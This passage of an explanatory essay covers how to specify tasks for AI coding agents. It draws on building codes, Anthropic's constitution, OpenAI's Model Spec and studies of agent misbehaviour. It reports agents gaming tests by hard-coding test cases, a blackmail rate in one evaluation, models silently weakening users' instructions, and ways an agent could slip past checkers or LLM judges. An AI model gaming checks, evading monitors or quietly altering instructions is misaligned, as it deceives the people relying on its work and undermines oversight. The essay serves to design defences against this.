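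The third kind was the least like the test, and the model trained on it also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. Training on cases close to the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it hides misbehaviour without removing much of it.

Reasons probably did not cause all of the improvement. To produce the better transcripts, the researchers gave the model extra instructions, such as to be transparent and to leave final decisions to people. These instructions may have changed more than its explanations. The advice data also needed a last step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles. Without that step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training.

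Stating the purpose might therefore help the shop, but Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on reasons, whereas the owner only adds two sentences to a request. Kutasov and colleagues also do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to game its rewards in training that encourages it. A test closer to the owner's case would be to give agents the impossible coding tasks from Zhong and colleagues, with and without a sentence about what the software is for.

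### Permission to stop

The purpose does not tell the agent what to do if a test is wrong. Suppose one of the three tests expects £9 and the price list says £11. The next addition limits the instruction to the situation its author had in mind:

> This covers changes to the price calculation. If a test contradicts the price list, or the repair needs changes elsewhere, stop and report it.

Building codes sometimes restrict a simple method to ordinary buildings. The equivalent in OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, is a "scope of autonomy". The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) requires an assistant and its user to share an understanding of which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, what it may spend or change, and when it must ask. The assistant must seek approval before going beyond that scope, even if going beyond it seems to be in the user's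 interest.

The study by Zhong and colleagues supports the part about stopping. Giving models the option to flag a task for a person sharply reduced gaming by GPT-5, though it did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. The part about scope is only plausible, because the study's tasks contained an outright contradiction and did not test whether an agent notices that it is in an unfamiliar situation. Under the earthquake rules, engineers whose designs fell outside the scope limit had to use a fuller analysis that turned out to be no better. Similarly, escalating to the shop's owner helps only if the owner knows the right price.

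Asking users to confirm too many steps can also defeat the purpose of asking. OpenAI warns that users who have to confirm trivial steps may get into the habit of approving everything.

This version still allows any shortcut that the agent does not consider a problem to report. For example, the agent may believe that adding a special case for three orders corrects the calculation.

### Limits outside the agent's control

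The owner can take some options away altogether:

> You can read the tests and the price list but not change them. Keep every existing feature.

These are hard minimums, like the limit on poor insulation that ASHRAE applies in addition to its whole-building energy comparison. The owner can enforce the first sentence with file permissions, whether or not the agent cooperates. The second sentence is only a request unless another test enforces it.

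The evidence supports hard limits when the environment enforces them. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, hiding the tests nearly ended gaming, though it also hurt honest work somewhat. Making the tests read-only is a milder step that leaves more room for gaming. The agent can no longer delete or alter a test, but it can still recognize the three orders.

A checker can look for that trick by searching the new code for details of the test orders, such as an unusual postcode. If it finds one, it should return "undecided" rather than "fail", because a legitimate price rule might mention the same postcode. ARCHER similarly uses a MANUAL_CHECK label to refer doubtful parking bays to a person.

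This third verdict is untested as a defence against an agent that is searching for a pass. Its value would depend on how the owner treats undecided work. If that work goes live while it waits for review, an agent has a reason to produce work that nobody can classify. If it counts as unfinished until someone rules on it, that reason disappears, but the reviewer becomes a bottleneck. An agent could also disguise the lookup so that the postcode never appears in the code.

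### More tests, and tests the agent never sees

Someone other than the first test writer can add more tests, written directly from the price list, that combine features, such as a heavy parcel sent to an island with a discount code. The owner can also require properties that hold for every order, for example that a heavier parcel never costs less to send to the same address. A program that looks up three answers would fail these tests.

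A new set of tests, like a second engineer's review, adds little if both writers misread the same line of the price list. Redundant checks could plausibly help, but the results so far are mixed. Adding combined tests helped on some of the projects Zhao and colleagues studied but not on others.

A safety margin is harder to build into software than into a steel frame. A delivery charge is either right or wrong, so it can't have a margin. The owner can leave a margin in quantities such as speed, by requiring an answer within half a second when customers would tolerate a full second. The steel-frame study showed that separate checks alone do not guarantee a margin.

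The next suggestion is to check the work with a measure that the agent did not optimize. Staff could price 200 real orders by hand, hide the answers from the agent, and compare them with the program's. Australia's metered office ratings work on the same principle. Two studies support using such measures to detect bad work. Hidden tests exposed the fake compiler in the study by Zhao and colleagues, and separate tests exposed many of the building designs in the study by Jiang and colleagues.

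The protection weakens if the owner keeps sending failed programs back for another attempt. If the 200 orders would miss 5% of faulty programs, the chance that at least one of 20 independent faulty attempts passes is about 64%. Kutasov and colleagues found a similar problem when training that closely resembled their test made the test less informative. The owner can limit the number of attempts or reserve another set of orders for a single final check. Neither measure will catch faults that occur only on rare orders missing from every set.

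Finally, before relying on the whole arrangement, the owner can ask another agent to write the worst program that passes it. Akchurin and colleagues exposed an uncalibrated safety factor in much the same way when they searched for the lightest steel frames. This could plausibly work for AI specifications, since the fake compiler shows that a search can find a nearly worthless program with an excellent score, although nobody had asked for one in that case.

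By the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, an imperfect score will usually have some weakness, so the owner should expect the search to find one. The owner should judge the specification by how bad the worst program is and how easily an agent finds it. The specification may be good enough if the search finds only slow or untidy programs, but if it finds one that overcharges every island, the owner has a new test to write. A search that finds no weakness is weaker evidence, because a more capable agent may find one later, so the owner should repeat the search with each new model.

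This is a lot of work for three failing tests. It makes sense for a shop that will let agents change its prices every week, but for a program that someone will run once, reading the code takes less work. No version of the specification would catch a mistake in the price list itself.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI combine rules and reasons

The specifications that AI companies write for their own models have to cover a wide range of behaviour. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. In *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on law and AI, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) put its length at 20,000 words and discuss how far it resembles a legal constitution. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, the aim is to teach the chatbot how to think and not just what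 to do. The January 2026 text explains the reasons for most of its guidance and keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to create weapons that could cause mass casualties. It therefore combines a flexible standard with fixed minimum requirements.

Anthropic also uses the constitution as training material. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about it and on stories of AIs behaving well, and the rate of blackmail in one test fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. However, the researchers found that a trained model could answer differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what it believes itself, so it had not fully taken on the character in the text.

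OpenAI relies more on explicit rules. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a few hard rules that users cannot override, a larger set of defaults that they can, lists of considerations for grey areas, and worked examples. A "chain of command" settles conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build products on its models, and from users. The Model Spec is written mainly for people. The company argues that intelligence alone cannot settle disputes about values, and that if the only rule were to be helpful and safe, people would have nothing specific to debate and the model would make all the decisions.

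The Model Spec also explains how to interpret instructions, much as courts have methods for reading statutes. It tells the assistant to consider the intent behind the words (OpenAI, 2025). In one example, a developer has set up an assistant for a recipe app, and a user asks for sports news. The developer never banned sports, but the recommended reply steers the user back to cooking because the request goes against the spirit of the instructions.

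The assistant may use OpenAI's goal of benefiting humanity to interpret a rule, but it may not act on that goal directly. Similarly, an official applying a building code may consult the code's purpose to settle what a clause means, but may not invent new requirements for the sake of safety.

The latest edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, dated October 29, 2026, moves somewhat towards Anthropic's approach. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need to understand human intentions and values to handle situations that their instructions do not address. The new edition starts from five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It keeps an updated chain of command and drops much of the detailed advice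 on style. The change may be smaller than it looks, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

Both companies can revise their documents much faster than code writers. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026, so the October 2026 edition was at least the fifth in 14 months. The International Code Council publishes a new edition of its codes every three years.

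*The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends quick updates and regular reviews for rules on new technology. It describes how, after the US restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified its chips to fall outside the limits. A year later, the government extended the restrictions to the modified chips with a rule that took effect in less than a week. The article also notes that agencies often treat compulsory reviews as a formality. AI companies face a further delay because changes to a specification have no effect until the company has trained a model to follow them, and OpenAI acknowledges that training can lag behind such changes.

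### Vague purposes and silent changes

One objection is that purposes are vague and can conflict. The shop's owner wants to charge correctly but also to keep customers, and an agent that finds islanders have been underpaying for years could reasonably worry about both. OpenAI similarly calls "Be honest" a good value but not a complete decision procedure.

A specification can rank its purposes, as the chain of command in OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions, and name a default for conflicts that the ranking doesn't settle. In the October 2025 edition, a model should do nothing when two of the highest rules conflict. Inaction is often safer for an agent that might delete files, but not always, since approval delays in England have left people living behind dangerous cladding.

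Examples can settle more, provided they deal with hard cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult decisions. Code writers avoided that problem when they wrote the rule for shopping malls, because officials had already ruled on real malls.

A harder objection is that an agent's discretion is difficult to audit. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 models on the same 145 lawful workplace requests, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. Models could suggest changes, but only separately from the draft. The study counted how often each model weakened or altered the instructions without disclosing it. Claude Opus 5.5 did this on 42.8% of the requests and Claude Fable 5.2 on 29.7%, against an average of 5.8% for the other 13 models. When AlShikh challenged 65 of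 the Claude changes, about three-quarters of the replies included an admission that the model had substituted its own judgment.

These results are consistent with the worry that a model taught to use judgment will use it where nobody asked. They do not establish that the constitution is the cause, because Anthropic's models differ from the others in many other ways. The counts also depend on what AlShikh treats as weakening an instruction. Still, a user who receives altered payment terms without a warning has a serious problem whatever the cause.

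One reply is to allow departures from the text only if the agent discloses them. The shop's specification could say:

> List anything you did differently from the instruction, and why.

This resembles the local building code that makes officials give written reasons when they refuse an alternative design. The owner can then reject a change or learn from it. But an agent that makes silent changes may also leave them off the list, so somebody has to compare a sample of requests with the finished work, as AlShikh did. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that do part of this job for OpenAI by measuring how well models follow its Model Spec. The tests use a few examples to cover as many of the document's statements as possible, so they can reveal common failures more easily than rare ones.

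### Is an AI judge just another proxy?

A company with millions of agent runs cannot have people read them all, so it may use an LLM to judge whether each result serves the specification's purpose. The LLM's judgment is another proxy, and an agent might learn to produce results that pass it without serving that purpose.

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) reports how well LLM judges detected cheating in Terminal-Wrench, a collection of recorded agent runs, some honest and some not. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, the judges caught 82% of the cheating when they could read everything, but only 44% when they saw the agent's commands and the results without its reasoning.

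The first figure is too high because the judges could also see the prompt that told the agent to cheat. With that prompt removed and explicit references to cheating edited out of the agent's reasoning, the judges caught 62%. The fall from 62% to 44% is a fairer measure of how much they depended on the agent's own account. New Zealand's officials had a similar weakness when they relied on appraisals based on suppliers' literature.

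Even a fairly good judge produces many false alarms if cheating is rare. Suppose agents cheat in 200 of 10,000 runs. A judge that catches 44% of the cheating and flags 5% of the honest runs would find 88 real cases and raise 490 false alarms, so only about 15% of its warnings would be right. The judge could still be useful, since a person would read 578 runs instead of 10,000, but it would miss 112 cases of cheating.

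The objection is therefore strongest against a judge that makes the final decision, or one whose approval the agent is trained to win, and weaker against one that only selects work for people to inspect. Where a direct measurement exists, it should come first. The shop can calculate what an island parcel should cost, and needs a judge only for questions such as whether the agent's explanation to the owner is honest.
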